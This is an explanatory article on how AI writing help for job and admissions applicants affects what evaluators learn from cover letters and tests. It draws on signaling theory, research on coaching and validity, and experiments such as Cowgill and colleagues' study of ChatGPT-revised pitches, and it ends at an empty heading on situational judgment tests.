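# AI coaching for applicants and what evaluators can still learn from applications

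## How applications inform gatekeepers, and what coaching can change

AI coaching for applicants is help from an artificial intelligence system to do better in a particular evaluation, such as a job application, an admissions essay, an interview or a grant proposal. The help usually comes from a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The evaluator is a gatekeeper, a person or office that decides who gets something scarce. Gatekeepers cannot observe in advance how well someone will do a job or a degree, so they judge from visible evidence such as a letter, a work history or a test score. Economists call such evidence a signal. Tutors and paid consultants coached applicants long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether coaching spoils the tests it prepares people for. The main change with AI is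 that help that once took a paid expert several hours now takes a few minutes and costs little or nothing.

Surveys disagree about how many applicants use AI. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), which represents US campus career offices and recruiters, surveyed more than 1,860 graduating seniors in spring 2026, and 46% said they had used AI in their job search (*Ready or Reluctant*, 2026). The figure for the previous class was 33%, and nearly two-thirds of those users got help with a cover letter (NACE, *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search*, 2026). Among job candidates in general, the research firm Gartner (2025) found 39% in late 2024, while Fortune (2025) quoted a report that three in four US job seekers polish their applications with AI. Wording probably explains some of the gap, since "polish" could mean little more than a spelling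 check. A recruiter reading a new graduate's letter in late 2026 could reasonably assume a roughly even chance that AI helped with it.

### One letter

A graduate applying to be an operations analyst at a medical equipment distributor pastes the job post and her résumé into a chatbot and asks for a cover letter. The company wants someone comfortable with messy data, and the draft connects this to a stock-taking spreadsheet from her summer job. The prose is clean and confident. She changes two words and sends the letter, four minutes after she started.

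The recruiter can still learn something from the letter. He can check the summer job and ask about the spreadsheet in an interview. But he also used to infer from how the letter was written that the applicant could write, could see which parts of her experience mattered to this employer, and wanted the job enough to spend an evening on the letter. How much of this he can still infer depends on why the inference used to work.

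### Why a signal has to cost something

The usual explanation comes from the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket because the employer commits before knowing what the worker can produce, and may not find out for some time. Until then, the employer has only the applicant's observable traits to go on. Spence reserved the word "signal" for traits that applicants can change by spending time, effort or money, which excludes fixed traits such as age. His main example was education, but a cover letter also fits the definition.

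A signal separates strong applicants from weak ones only if it costs the strong ones less to produce. Spence's costs include time and mental strain as well as money. If the signal cost everyone the same, all applicants would face the same choice with the same reward and make the same decision, so the employer could learn nothing from it.

His numerical example also applies to letters. Suppose half the applicants are weak and worth 1 to the employer, and half are strong and worth 2. Let *y* measure tailoring, or how closely a letter matches the particular job post. Writing a letter of level *y* takes a weak applicant *y* in effort and a strong applicant *y*/2. The employer believes that anyone whose letter reaches some threshold *y*\* is strong, and he pays those applicants 2 and everyone else 1. (In real hiring the first reward for a letter is a callback, such as a message or an interview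 invitation, but the logic is the same.) A weak applicant will not write such a letter if the effort, *y*\*, is more than the gain of 1. A strong applicant will if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions. At 1.5, for instance, a weak applicant would need 1.5 in effort to gain 1, while a strong one needs only 0.75. Only strong applicants reach the threshold, so the employer's belief proves correct and he keeps it.

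If a chatbot cuts the cost of any letter to a tenth for everyone, the same letter costs a weak applicant 0.15 and a strong one 0.075. Both send it, and an employer who keeps paying 2 overpays for half his hires until he learns from experience. In theory he could separate the two groups again by raising the threshold to between 10 and 20, because strong applicants still have the lower cost. But nobody can tailor a letter ten times as closely as one that already fits the post. Spence anticipated this sort of limit when he pointed out that a difference in cost is not sufficient, because applicants also need enough levels of the signal to choose from within the right range of costs.

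A chatbot might also make letters equally easy for everyone to write, by supplying the skill that gave strong applicants their advantage. No threshold would then separate strong applicants from weak ones, but applicants may still send letters. Suppose the employer treats a missing letter as proof of a weak applicant, and otherwise pays the average, 1.5. Then everyone sends a letter as long as it costs less than 0.5, and the employer learns nothing from them. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, took a similar view of AI-written letters in a column for Knowledge at Wharton, where he argued that a tailored letter used to set an applicant apart but is now merely expected.

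Whether applicants should regret this is less clear. When the letter works as a signal, strong applicants in the example get 1.25 (the wage of 2 less the effort of 0.75). If nobody signalled and the employer paid everyone the average, they would get 1.5. Strong applicants do better with a working signal only when they are scarce enough. If four in five applicants are weak, for example, the average falls to 1.2, which is less than 1.25. Many sought-after jobs probably have applicant pools more like this one. The example also leaves out the benefit of getting the right people into the right jobs, which Spence accepted as a real return on signalling.

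### Ability and interest

Kessler separates a candidate's quality from her interest in a particular job, both of which employers used to infer from a good cover letter. A recruiter can judge ability from a letter only if capable applicants can write it faster than less capable ones, say in an hour rather than a weekend. He can judge interest as long as the letter takes everyone some effort, because someone who badly wants the job will spend an evening on it and someone sending out eighty applications will not, even if the two write equally well.

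A tool could remove one kind of evidence and leave the other. If software brought every letter up to the same standard but took three hours to use, recruiters would lose their evidence of ability and keep their evidence of interest. An LLM that drafts a letter in a minute especially weakens the evidence of interest, because a person with eighty applications can now tailor all of them.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that before Freelancer.com, a large online market for short jobs, introduced an AI writing tool, closely tailored letters drew more callbacks. Once the tool arrived, employers could not see who had used it. The earlier callbacks suggest that employers valued tailoring, though they may have been wrong to. Spence warned that a trait can be a signal for some kinds of work and useless for others. A polished letter from a would-be copywriter is a sample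 of the job, but one from a would-be welder was never much evidence of anything, so recruiters hiring welders lose little if they can no longer rely on it.

### Three ways coaching can raise a score

Spence's example is about what people will spend to show a fixed ability. Coaching can also change the ability, or change how well a score reflects it. The more useful framework for these effects comes from educational testing, where people had argued for decades about preparation for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Messick (1981), in *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy*, separated three possible reasons why a coached student scores higher. Each has a different effect on predictive validity, the correlation between a selection score and later performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that later performance rises exactly in step with the score, and 0 would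 mean that the two have no linear relation. Real selection methods have correlations well below 1. Stemig, Sackett and Lievens, in *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, cite an average of 0.26 for situational judgment tests, which ask applicants to choose the best response to a described situation, and consider that good.

**Inflation.** Coaching can raise an applicant's score without improving the ability being measured. Messick called this artifice, meaning stratagems and tricks for picking answers. In hiring, an applicant who cannot analyse data might send a letter in which a chatbot has written that she has done so for years. High scorers then include both able people and well-coached ones, and predictive validity falls. The US Federal Aviation Administration worried about this in its selection test for air traffic controllers. Heil, Detwiler and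 colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Practice and Coaching*, thought it conceivable that coaching could turn an applicant's fail into a pass without making them any better at the job. Coaching harms validity when it raises some scores more than others. If it added ten points to every score, the ranking and the correlation with job performance would stay the same, although more people would clear a fixed pass mark.

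Coaching can remove handicaps that have nothing to do with the work but make some applicants score below their true level. A capable network engineer who learned English at thirty may write a stiff letter full of small errors, and the recruiter marks him down. Once an LLM has corrected the grammar, the letter is better evidence of his engineering ability. Unfamiliarity with the format can also be a handicap. A candidate may do badly in a first structured interview simply because she does not know that the interviewer wants a specific past episode, which a coach can explain in five minutes. In these cases, coaching raises predictive validity. *Effects of test preparation on the validity of a graduate admissions test* (Powers, 1985) found signs of such a rise, with scores on the test's analytical section tracking academic performance more closely after preparation. This reasoning assumes that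 the handicap is irrelevant to the job. If the engineer will spend his days writing to English-speaking customers, his grammar matters to the recruiter, and correcting it inflates his application.

Coaching can improve the ability a test measures. For example, a would-be analyst spends six weeks on database exercises with a chatbot that explains her mistakes. She passes the technical test and later writes sound queries at work. Her score and her performance have both improved, so the test predicts as well as it did before. Stemig and colleagues therefore put the effect on validity at zero, while Messick counted real improvement as good for validity as well as for the student.

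The table shows the arithmetic for four imaginary applicants, A to D, whose scores would track performance perfectly if nothing interfered. Each set of four numbers is in order from A to D.

| Effect of coaching | Scores before | Scores after | Later job performance | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates A's score | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
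| Removes D's handicap | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Improves A's ability | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inflation and real improvement produce the same scores, with A moving from last place to a tie for first. The recruiter therefore cannot tell from the scores whether he is about to make a good hire or a bad one, and he may need to watch A at work for months to find out.

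In *Coaching and Test Validity* (Carnegie Foundation, 2007), Lloyd Bond described the same outcomes as changes in the gatekeeper's decision. Real improvement moves someone from rightly rejected to rightly accepted. Removing a handicap moves someone from wrongly rejected to rightly accepted, and nobody could reasonably object to either. Inflation moves someone from rightly rejected to wrongly accepted. When there is only one vacancy, that mistake also denies the job to the applicant who should have had it.

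### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising one's score with an evaluator without improving what the evaluator wants to measure or showing it more accurately. Of Messick's three effects, only score inflation fits this definition, so a higher score doesn't prove gaming. In an experiment with an Israeli university entrance test, Allalouf and Ben Shakhar, in *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*, found that a coaching course raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation without reducing their predictive validity.

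The definition also doesn't depend on rules or motives. An engineer who secretly fixes his grammar with an LLM, despite an employer's ban on AI, has broken a rule and perhaps deserves to lose the job, but he hasn't gamed anything if the job needs no written English. An applicant who accepts a flattering exaggeration from a tool the employer provides is gaming, even if she feels innocent. Whether an applicant is gaming depends largely on what the evaluator wants to measure, and many employers who ask for a cover letter have probably never decided what that is.

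One tool can produce all three effects, sometimes within a single letter. Suppose the chatbot corrected two of the graduate's prepositions and added the spreadsheet, which she would not have thought to mention. Both changes help the recruiter see what she can do. If it also wrote that she "led" the stock-taking, when she had shared the work with a colleague, it inflated her role. If she had stopped to ask why an employer would care about the spreadsheet, she might have learned something about an analyst's work and become a slightly better candidate. The letter looks like an evening's effort but took four minutes, so it exaggerates her interest in the job even if every statement about her ability is fair.

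A recruiter with two hundred letters needs to know which effect dominates across the whole pile. Early findings are mixed. Cui and colleagues cite one study in which older, non-generative writing assistance helped online workers get hired and left employers no less satisfied, as one would expect if it mostly removed handicaps. They also cite an experiment in which generative AI reduced screening accuracy, meaning how closely evaluators' judgments match applicants' true quality. Much depends on whether the help benefits weaker or stronger applicants more.

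## When AI help hides ability and when it reveals it

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) models how the effect of AI depends on whose letters it improves most, and tests the model with experiments in hiring and startup investing. AI made evaluators slightly less accurate overall, but it may have made them more accurate about people from non-English-speaking countries.

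### The parts of a letter

In the model, the quality of a letter is a sum:

*s* = *a* + *e* + *G*·*g* + noise

The signal *s* is how good the letter looks, *a* is the applicant's effort, and *e* is the applicant's expertise, which is all the employer cares about. *G* is 1 when AI is available and 0 when it isn't. The boost *g* is how much AI improves an applicant's letter, which varies from person to person. Noise is luck, such as writing the letter on a bad evening. The employer sees *s*, knows whether AI is available, and pays the applicant a share *r* of the inferred expertise.

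Effort does not affect how accurately the employer can estimate expertise. Suppose he raises his estimate by π for each extra point of letter quality. One more unit of effort then earns an applicant *r*π, whether she is an expert or a novice. An effort of *a* costs her *a*²/2, so the next unit costs *a*, and every applicant chooses *a* = *r*π. The employer can work this out and subtract it from the quality of every letter. Applicants still have to make the effort, because anyone who didn't would look less expert than she is. In Spence's model, strong applicants put more into the signal because it costs them less, but here experts put in the same effort as novices and get better letters.

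The employer's error is the squared distance between his estimate and the applicant's true expertise, *e*. Without letters, his best guess for everyone is the average, and his average error is the variance of *e*. If letter quality has a correlation of ρ with expertise, it accounts for a share ρ² of that variance, leaving an average error of (1 − ρ²) times the variance of *e*. Screening is therefore more accurate when ρ² is higher, so the effect of AI depends on whether it raises or lowers ρ².

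Which of these happens depends on the covariance of *e* and *g*, which is positive if experts gain more from AI than novices do and negative if novices gain more.

### A worked example

If expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, each accounts for half the variance in letters written without AI, and the average error is 0.50. Suppose AI then adds a boost with a variance of 0.25.

| Covariance of expertise and boost | Variance of letter quality | ρ² | Average error |
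|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 (novices gain more) | 1.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 2.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| +0.11 (break-even) | 2.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +0.3 (experts gain more) | 2.85 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

At −0.3, an applicant who is one point more expert than a rival writes a letter that is only 0.7 points better on average, because AI has given the rival 0.3 points more than it gave her. This compression increases the error because luck is as large as before and now outweighs her lead more often. If letters involved no luck and the boost depended only on expertise, compression would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same and the employer could rescale the scores. With luck, compression alone raises the error from 0.50 to 0.67. The rest of the rise, to 0.70, comes from differences in the boost between equally expert people, some of whom are better at prompting,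 which act as extra noise.

At a covariance of 0 there is no compression, but the extra noise remains. Experts therefore have to gain somewhat more than novices to offset the noise, which puts the break-even point above 0.

An equal boost for all applicants does no harm, because the employer can subtract it. But in 2026 only some applicants use AI, and recruiters usually can't tell which. Suppose AI adds one point to the letters of a random half of applicants. The boost then has a variance of 0.25 and no covariance with expertise, so the error rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. If the other half also used AI, the error would return to 0.50. By this logic, a pool in which about half the applicants use AI, as about half of US graduates now do, is close to the worst case, and wider use would make letters more informative again.

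The table also shows that letters can become more varied and less informative at the same time. When the covariance is 0, the variance of the letters rises from 2.00 to 2.25, and the error rises too. Cowgill and colleagues prove that the variance of the letters shrinks only when the covariance is below minus half the variance of the boost, which is −0.125 here. So even if this year's letters differ widely, a recruiter can't infer from this that they are still worth reading.

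The average error also doesn't show which applicants get misjudged. In the −0.3 case, the employer's error about an applicant of average expertise falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.21, because he trusts letters less and guesses closer to the average for everyone. But his error about an outstanding applicant, two standard deviations above the average, rises from 1.25 to 2.19. An employer with one vacancy cares mainly about outstanding applicants, so the average probably understates his loss.

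Accuracy also improves if the covariance is extremely negative, because experts then send the worst letters and the employer can learn to look for those. In this example the covariance would have to be below −1.11, but with these variances it cannot go below −0.5. Cowgill and colleagues doubt that this happens often in practice.

A strongly positive covariance is easier to imagine. One illustration is an informal demonstration by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. She and a trained artist each produced pictures with and without DALL·E, an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results blind. Both improved with AI, but the artist improved far more because he or she could ask for specific techniques and draw comparisons from art history. With only one artist and one novice, the demonstration shows little more than that AI can help a skilled person more than a novice.

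Whether AI hides or reveals ability also depends on the task. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, Cowgill suggested that negative covariance is common because many tests have a maximum score that strong candidates nearly reach unaided, so AI can raise only the other candidates' scores much. A cover letter is probably a test of this kind, as there is a limit to how good one can be. Fradkin gave the counterexample of a take-home data analysis for a job interview, where the maximum is very high and a skilled analyst can do much more with AI than a beginner can.

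### The experiments

Cowgill and colleagues ran their experiments in spring and summer 2023 on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. They hired 343 people to write pitches and 801 to judge them, at about $12 an hour. In the hiring experiment, the writers had worked in either data science or management consulting. In the startup experiment, they were entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education.

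Each writer produced four pitches. They first wrote two without help, one for their own field and one for the other field, where they were told to make unrelated experience sound as relevant as possible. They then revised both with ChatGPT, using a free account or one they already had. The free chatbot of 2023 was much weaker than what applicants use today. Every writer was an expert in one field and a novice in the other, so differences in general writing talent could not explain differences between the expert and novice pitches.

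The evaluators had experience hiring or investing in the relevant field. Each read eight pitches. Each pitch had a 50% chance of being a ChatGPT version, and those versions were labeled as such. For each pitch, the evaluators estimated the probability that the writer had experience in the field, in steps of 20 percentage points. They also rated the pitch from 1 to 5 and said how much they would pay, up to $100, for a further check, which was a background investigation in hiring and market research on the idea for startups.

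ChatGPT made the pitches look better and more alike. The average rating rose from 2.83 to 2.91, and the variance of the ratings fell by about 9%. An automatic readability score moved from a high school senior's level to a college senior's, and its variance fell by more than half. Evaluators evidently considered sophisticated prose only a small part of a good pitch.

The evaluators estimated on average that 45% of the writers were experts, with or without ChatGPT, when the true share was half. But ChatGPT made it harder to tell which writers were the experts, raising screening errors by 4 to 9% on the study's measures. The evaluators also offered to pay 6 to 9% more for the further check, or a little over $2 per pitch. The offer was hypothetical, but it suggests that they knew the pitches had become less reliable. When the researchers later asked people with hiring experience which costlier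 evidence they would prefer, interviews came first.

The 4 to 9% range comes from two different measures. The 4% is a rise in the evaluators' uncertainty, meaning how close their estimates were to 50%, and the 9% is a rise in the logarithm of their squared errors. The squared errors rose only from 0.304 to 0.308, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two error results differ because logarithms give great weight to small errors. With ChatGPT, the share of estimates that were almost exactly right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were badly wrong fell slightly, from 17% to 16%, as evaluators hedged more.

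More hedging is not obviously bad for the evaluators, because their judgment was poor and overconfident to begin with. Even on unaided pitches, their squared error was higher than the 0.25 they would have had by answering 50% every time. They were also far too sure of themselves. In the model, an employer's uncertainty equals his average squared error, but in the experiment the uncertainty was about 0.17 and the error about 0.30.

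A simpler comparison is consistent with the headline finding. Without ChatGPT, the evaluators gave real experts an average probability of 47% and novices 42%. With it, they gave experts 47% and novices 44%. The gap shrank from about five percentage points to three, though a change of that size could be due to chance. Evaluators probably got little information from pitches before AI and somewhat less afterwards.

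### Who gained from ChatGPT

The researchers had each writer's pitches with and without ChatGPT, so they could estimate the covariance directly. It was −0.012 (p = 0.072), which is suggestive evidence at best that it differs from 0. Because half of the pitches came from experts, this means ChatGPT raised the experts' ratings by about 0.05 points less than the novices' on a five-point scale, a tiny difference. In the model, though, AI can do harm even when the covariance is near 0, because an uneven boost adds noise.

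The small average combines two opposite results. For writers from English-speaking countries such as the US and South Africa, the covariance was −0.034, meaning experts gained about 0.14 points less than novices. For writers from countries such as Poland and Mexico, it was +0.056, and experts gained about 0.22 points more than novices. Both estimates are clearly different from 0.

Screening accuracy followed the same pattern. In the regression on logarithms, ChatGPT raised the typical squared error by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries and lowered it by about 16% for other writers. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people need some command of English to question the chatbot and catch its mistakes. For example, a Polish education entrepreneur whose general English is weak still knows the English names of the software in her field and can use them to steer ChatGPT. In retail,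 she has neither strong general English nor the specialist vocabulary. To support this explanation, the researchers asked an LLM whether each revised pitch had changed its subject. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, pitches changed subject about four percentage points more often in the writer's own field than in the other one.

This is the paper's most hopeful finding but one of its less secure ones. Only about a quarter of the writers came from non-English-speaking countries. The evaluators' uncertainty, the other measure of accuracy, did not differ significantly between the groups. ChatGPT also raised the average rating less for writers from those countries than for the rest, although the model predicts the opposite.

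Fradkin objected to the sample as a whole, arguing that no real expert in data science would write pitches for $12 an hour and that the size of the effect among Prolific users is weak evidence about any actual market. Cowgill replied that the theory requires only that some people be more expert than others, and he accepted the description of the paper as a proof of concept. That description seems right, since the experiment shows that AI can move accuracy in either direction, but its percentages are a poor guide to what happens in real recruiting.

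Another weakness of the design is that the ChatGPT version always came second, after the writer had composed a pitch unaided, so any benefit from revising is counted as a benefit of ChatGPT. The writers also worked differently from someone who pastes in a job post and sends whatever comes back. A writer who starts from her own draft probably keeps more of what she knows in the final version, especially if she is an expert with more knowledge to include.

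### What the model leaves out

The evaluators in the experiment knew which pitches had AI help. Wright told Columbia Business School that the team was interested in the longer term, when everyone writes with AI and evaluators know it. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the problem of a mixed pool, where a recruiter cannot tell a naturally good letter from an ordinary one improved by AI. Present losses could therefore be larger than the experiment suggests, even with the same chatbots.

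An appendix to the paper extends the model to hidden AI use. The equations keep their form if *g* stands for how much an applicant uses AI and each unit of use brings the same benefit. The effect then depends on the covariance between expertise and use. Hidden use can help the employer if capable people take up AI sooner, but it makes his job harder if people turn to it mainly because they have little to say.

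The model also assumes that the boost is unrelated to luck. This excludes cases where AI removes a handicap such as the network engineer's stiff English, which counts as noise in the model. Suppose AI cancels half of the noise in every letter. This boost has a variance of 0.25 and no covariance with expertise, like the boost in the third row of the table, but the error falls to 0.20 instead of rising to 0.56. The covariance with expertise therefore determines whether AI help hides or reveals ability only if AI doesn't also correct the other things that distort a letter. When Benzell asked whether any other parameters could matter, Cowgill said that the paper considered none. Corrected English may well explain part of the result for non-English-speaking countries.

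The model also leaves out applicants' interest in the job. Everyone in it makes the same effort, so a letter cannot show who wants the job most. Fradkin thought cover letters were mostly for showing this interest, since an employer can often check skills elsewhere in the application.

Finally, the employer in the model wants to know what an applicant can do without AI. For many jobs, the employer should already be asking what she can do with it. If an analyst will work with an LLM all day, her skill at using it is part of what the employer is paying for, and the improvement it made to her letter is partly evidence of that skill. The evidence is weak if the chatbot would have written much the same letter for anyone.

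### People who are better at gaming

Cowgill and colleagues treat the boost as a fixed trait, and in their main model a more desirable job raises everyone's effort equally. In practice, some people respond to high stakes much more than others, for instance by hiring a consultant or rewriting a letter repeatedly. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this difference. Each person has a natural action, what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, how easily she can improve on that action. An observer sees only the result and cannot separate the two. As the stakes rise, or as the result becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

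*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a simple formula for this. Applied to letters, the formula is quality = η + *m*βγ, where η is the letter's natural quality, *m* is how easy letters are to manipulate, β is how strongly the employer's decision depends on them, and γ is the applicant's gaming ability. Applicants therefore game letters more when the employer relies on them more.

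Suppose η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, *m* is also 1, and the employer always subtracts the average amount of gaming. If he takes letters at face value, with β at 1, his average squared error is 1, the same as if he ignored them. If he keeps adjusting β to fit the letters he receives, it settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. Committing in advance to a β of 0.59 lowers the error slightly, to 0.29. Once the letters arrive, he will be tempted to rely on them more, but if applicants expect him to do so, they will game more and he will lose the benefit. The commitment is also hard to keep in a competitive market, where an employer who underuses good information loses candidates to others who don't.

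One way to model AI is to increase *m*. If *m* doubles, the employer who keeps adjusting ends up with a β of 0.50, and his error rises from 0.32 to 0.50. But AI may also make people more equal in gaming ability. Before chatbots, an applicant with a paid consultant or a well-connected parent could improve a letter with far less effort than one without. If everyone became equally good at gaming, the employer could subtract the same amount from every letter and recover its natural quality exactly. Free AI coaching could therefore make letters more or less informative, depending on whether it narrows the differences in gaming ability enough to offset the overall increase in gaming.

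The model also predicts that letters for the most desirable jobs will be the least informative, because applicants respond most to the stakes there. Frankel and Kartik add that showing the same evidence to more observers can make it less useful to those who already see it. Applicants have more reason to polish a profile that a hundred employers will read than a letter to one of them.

All of this assumes that the gatekeeper doesn't care about gaming ability, but maybe he should. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested this with the ENEM, a national exam in Brazil. Many students took it when it only measured the quality of their school. Between 2009 and 2017, the country's selective federal universities adopted it for admissions, at different times in different states, so similar students took the same exam with very different stakes. When the stakes rose, the gap in average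 scores between private and public school students widened by about 10%. Scores rose especially fast at private schools with a curriculum built around test preparation. The scores still became more informative, even though this looks like the muddling that Frankel and Kartik describe. Their correlations with whether students stayed in college and graduated rose by roughly 10 to 30%, even among students on the same college programmes.

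Reyes and colleagues found that the private school students had improved on a wide range of skills, particularly those that best predicted success in college. Their preparation had taught them something useful, shown that they could work hard, or both. Students who spend months preparing for an exam have to learn some mathematics. A letter written by a chatbot probably doesn't teach applicants anything useful or show that they can work hard, because they can send an excellent one without reading it.

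## What coaching did to tests and interviews before AI

Most researchers who study human coaching have measured only how much it raises scores, because checking how well those scores predict performance means waiting months or years for grades or job ratings. As a result, there is plenty of evidence that coaching can raise scores, but much less on whether it makes them worse predictors of performance.

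Besides lowering predictive validity, inflated scores can lead a gatekeeper to expect too much of coached applicants as a group. If everyone who pays for coaching gains ten points without improving the skills the test is meant to measure, a coached applicant who scores 600 will tend to do worse later than an uncoached one with the same score. Psychologists call this overprediction.

### Taking the same test twice

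The simplest way to prepare for a test is to take it beforehand. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of practice on cognitive ability tests, covering 107 samples and 134,436 participants. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Gains were larger when people were also coached or took an identical version of the test. The analysis did not establish whether the new scores were better or worse evidence of ability.

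*Can I Retake It?*, by Van Iddekinge, Morgeson and colleagues, has unusually good data on that question. It studied a government organization whose staff reviewed scientific and technical material and took a test of legal knowledge to win promotion. Promoted staff kept the same job but no longer needed a supervisor's approval for certain decisions, so the researchers could compare job ratings for people who had passed and people who had failed. Most employers never see how the applicants they reject would have performed.

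Of the 275 people who failed, 192 tried again, on average about four months later. Their scores rose by 0.93 standard deviations. Van Iddekinge and colleagues attribute 44% of this rise to regression to the mean. Many people who fail a test had a bad day, and they tend to do better next time whatever they do in between. Among the 136 people who tried again and had job ratings, second scores correlated with the ratings at 0.38, compared with 0.27 for first scores.

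This comparison slightly understates how well the first test predicted performance. Everyone in the group had failed it, so their first scores lay close together, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. Applying the standard correction to the paper's figures gives roughly 0.41 for the first scores and 0.47 for the second, about half the original gap. The results for all 403 candidates with job ratings mostly avoid this problem. Their first scores had a correlation of 0.48 with performance, which rose to 0.51 when the researchers substituted retest scores for people who had failed and tried again. Retaking the test evidently did not make scores less predictive and may have made them slightly more so. Candidates who waited longer also improved a bit more, so some had probably learned more law in the meantime.

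Candidates who retake an identical ability test have less to learn, and their second score seems about as predictive as their first. *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting* covers 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs. According to Van Iddekinge and colleagues' summary of its results, first scores on the cognitive test had a correlation of 0.27 with later training exams, and second scores had a correlation of 0.31, a difference that could be due to chance.

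### Admissions tests

The long dispute over the SAT was mostly about how much coaching helps. In 1965 the College Board, which runs the test, put the average gain at under ten points on a scale from 200 to 800. Coaching companies later promised hundreds of points. In the late 1970s the US Federal Trade Commission investigated and found gains of 20 to 30 points on each section at the most effective of the schools it studied.

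These estimates are hard to get right because students choose whether to take a course. Those who take one differ from other students in many ways that also affect scores, and they are more likely to study on their own. In a simple comparison, the effects of these differences look like effects of the course. When researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the SAT, reanalysed the Commission's data, they found that coached students had already been improving faster than others before the course began. This explained some of their apparent gain on the verbal section.

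Probably the best estimates come from a 1999 study by Powers and his ETS colleague Don Rock. They surveyed SAT takers and estimated the effect of commercial courses, adjusting in several ways for background and other preparation. The estimated gains were 6 to 12 points on the verbal section and 13 to 26 on mathematics, roughly 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. ETS had an obvious interest in small numbers, but an experiment, also run by ETS researchers, gave similar results. It avoided self-selection by randomly assigning students to verbal preparation programmes in secondary schools, which raised scores by 4 to 16 points. Longer courses don't help much more. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar cite an estimate that 20 hours of coaching adds about 0.2 standard deviations in mathematics, and that doubling the gain takes 120 hours.

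Unfamiliar question formats are much easier to coach. When the GRE, the American graduate school admissions test, added an analytical section in the late 1970s, researchers mailed practice materials to a random sample of test takers. About four hours of self-study raised scores by roughly 53 points, again on a 200 to 800 scale. The board in charge of the test then dropped the two most coachable question types.

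Preparation probably made scores on this section more accurate as well as higher, though. Powers compared ten randomly assigned kinds of preparation and found that scores tended to match undergraduate grades more closely in groups that had spent more time preparing. The students had already earned most of those grades, so practice could hardly have improved them. More likely, it cleared up confusion about the format. The board's decision is still defensible, because a question that works well only after four hours of practice is unfair to anyone who hasn't practised.

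The Israeli experiment by Allalouf and Ben Shakhar tested more directly whether an ordinary coaching course makes test scores less predictive. They randomly assigned 366 students, about three-quarters to a 40-hour, six-week course and the rest to wait for the course until after a second test. For students whose results they could trace, they compared test scores with marks in the national school-leaving exams. The correlation rose from the first test to the second by 0.06 in the coached group and by 0.05 in the uncoached group. The exam marks were an imperfect measure because students had earned some of them before the course. All the students had also taken the entrance test before, so the course could do little to make it more familiar.

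Allalouf and Ben Shakhar found no significant overprediction either, but their experiment was too small to rule it out. If coaching had raised students' scores by a quarter of a standard deviation without improving their marks, the correlation of about 0.47 between scores and marks implies that coached students would have earned marks about 0.12 standard deviations lower than uncoached students with the same score. The standard error for comparing 207 coached students with 67 uncoached students is also about 0.12, so the experiment would probably have missed the difference.

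An effect this hard to detect is also fairly harmless to a test's validity. If a test has a predictive validity of 0.50 and coaching raises the scores of a random half of the applicants by a quarter of a standard deviation without improving the ability it measures, validity falls only to 0.496. *Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT* (Baydar, 1990) reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic simulation, which used data from four colleges and counted only gains from test-specific tricks. If the share of coached students grew by one percentage point a year, coaching probably lowered the SAT's validity by no more than 1% in ten years. Validity actually fell by about 8% between 1976 and 1985, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

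When coaching raises scores a lot, the scores can overstate how well students will do later. Allalouf and Ben Shakhar describe a 1965 study by J. E. Marron of long preparatory courses for students headed to US military academies and selective colleges. Scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and in the programmes with the largest gains, students later did worse than their scores predicted.

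Coached students at a new Australian medical school also did worse than expected, but probably not because coaching had inflated their admission scores. Griffin, Yeomans and Wilson (2013), in *Students coached for an admission test perform less well*, followed the school's first two cohorts. Students who had paid for coaching earned lower grades than the others, even after the researchers controlled for admission scores and earlier academic results, though the difference was significant in only one cohort. But the coaching hardly raised scores. Griffin, Carless and Wilson, in *The effect of commercial coaching on selection test performance*, studied 402 school students, over half of them coached, and found no effect on two of the test's three sections. The coached students did slightly better on the third, which tested non-verbal reasoning.

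Griffin and Hu's *Reducing the impact of coaching on selection into medicine* (2015) suggests another explanation: students who rely on coaching may cope less well in a course that doesn't provide it. If so, knowing that an applicant paid for coaching would give the school information that her score doesn't. The school would have trouble using this information, though, because applicants would stop admitting to coaching.

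### Situational judgment tests

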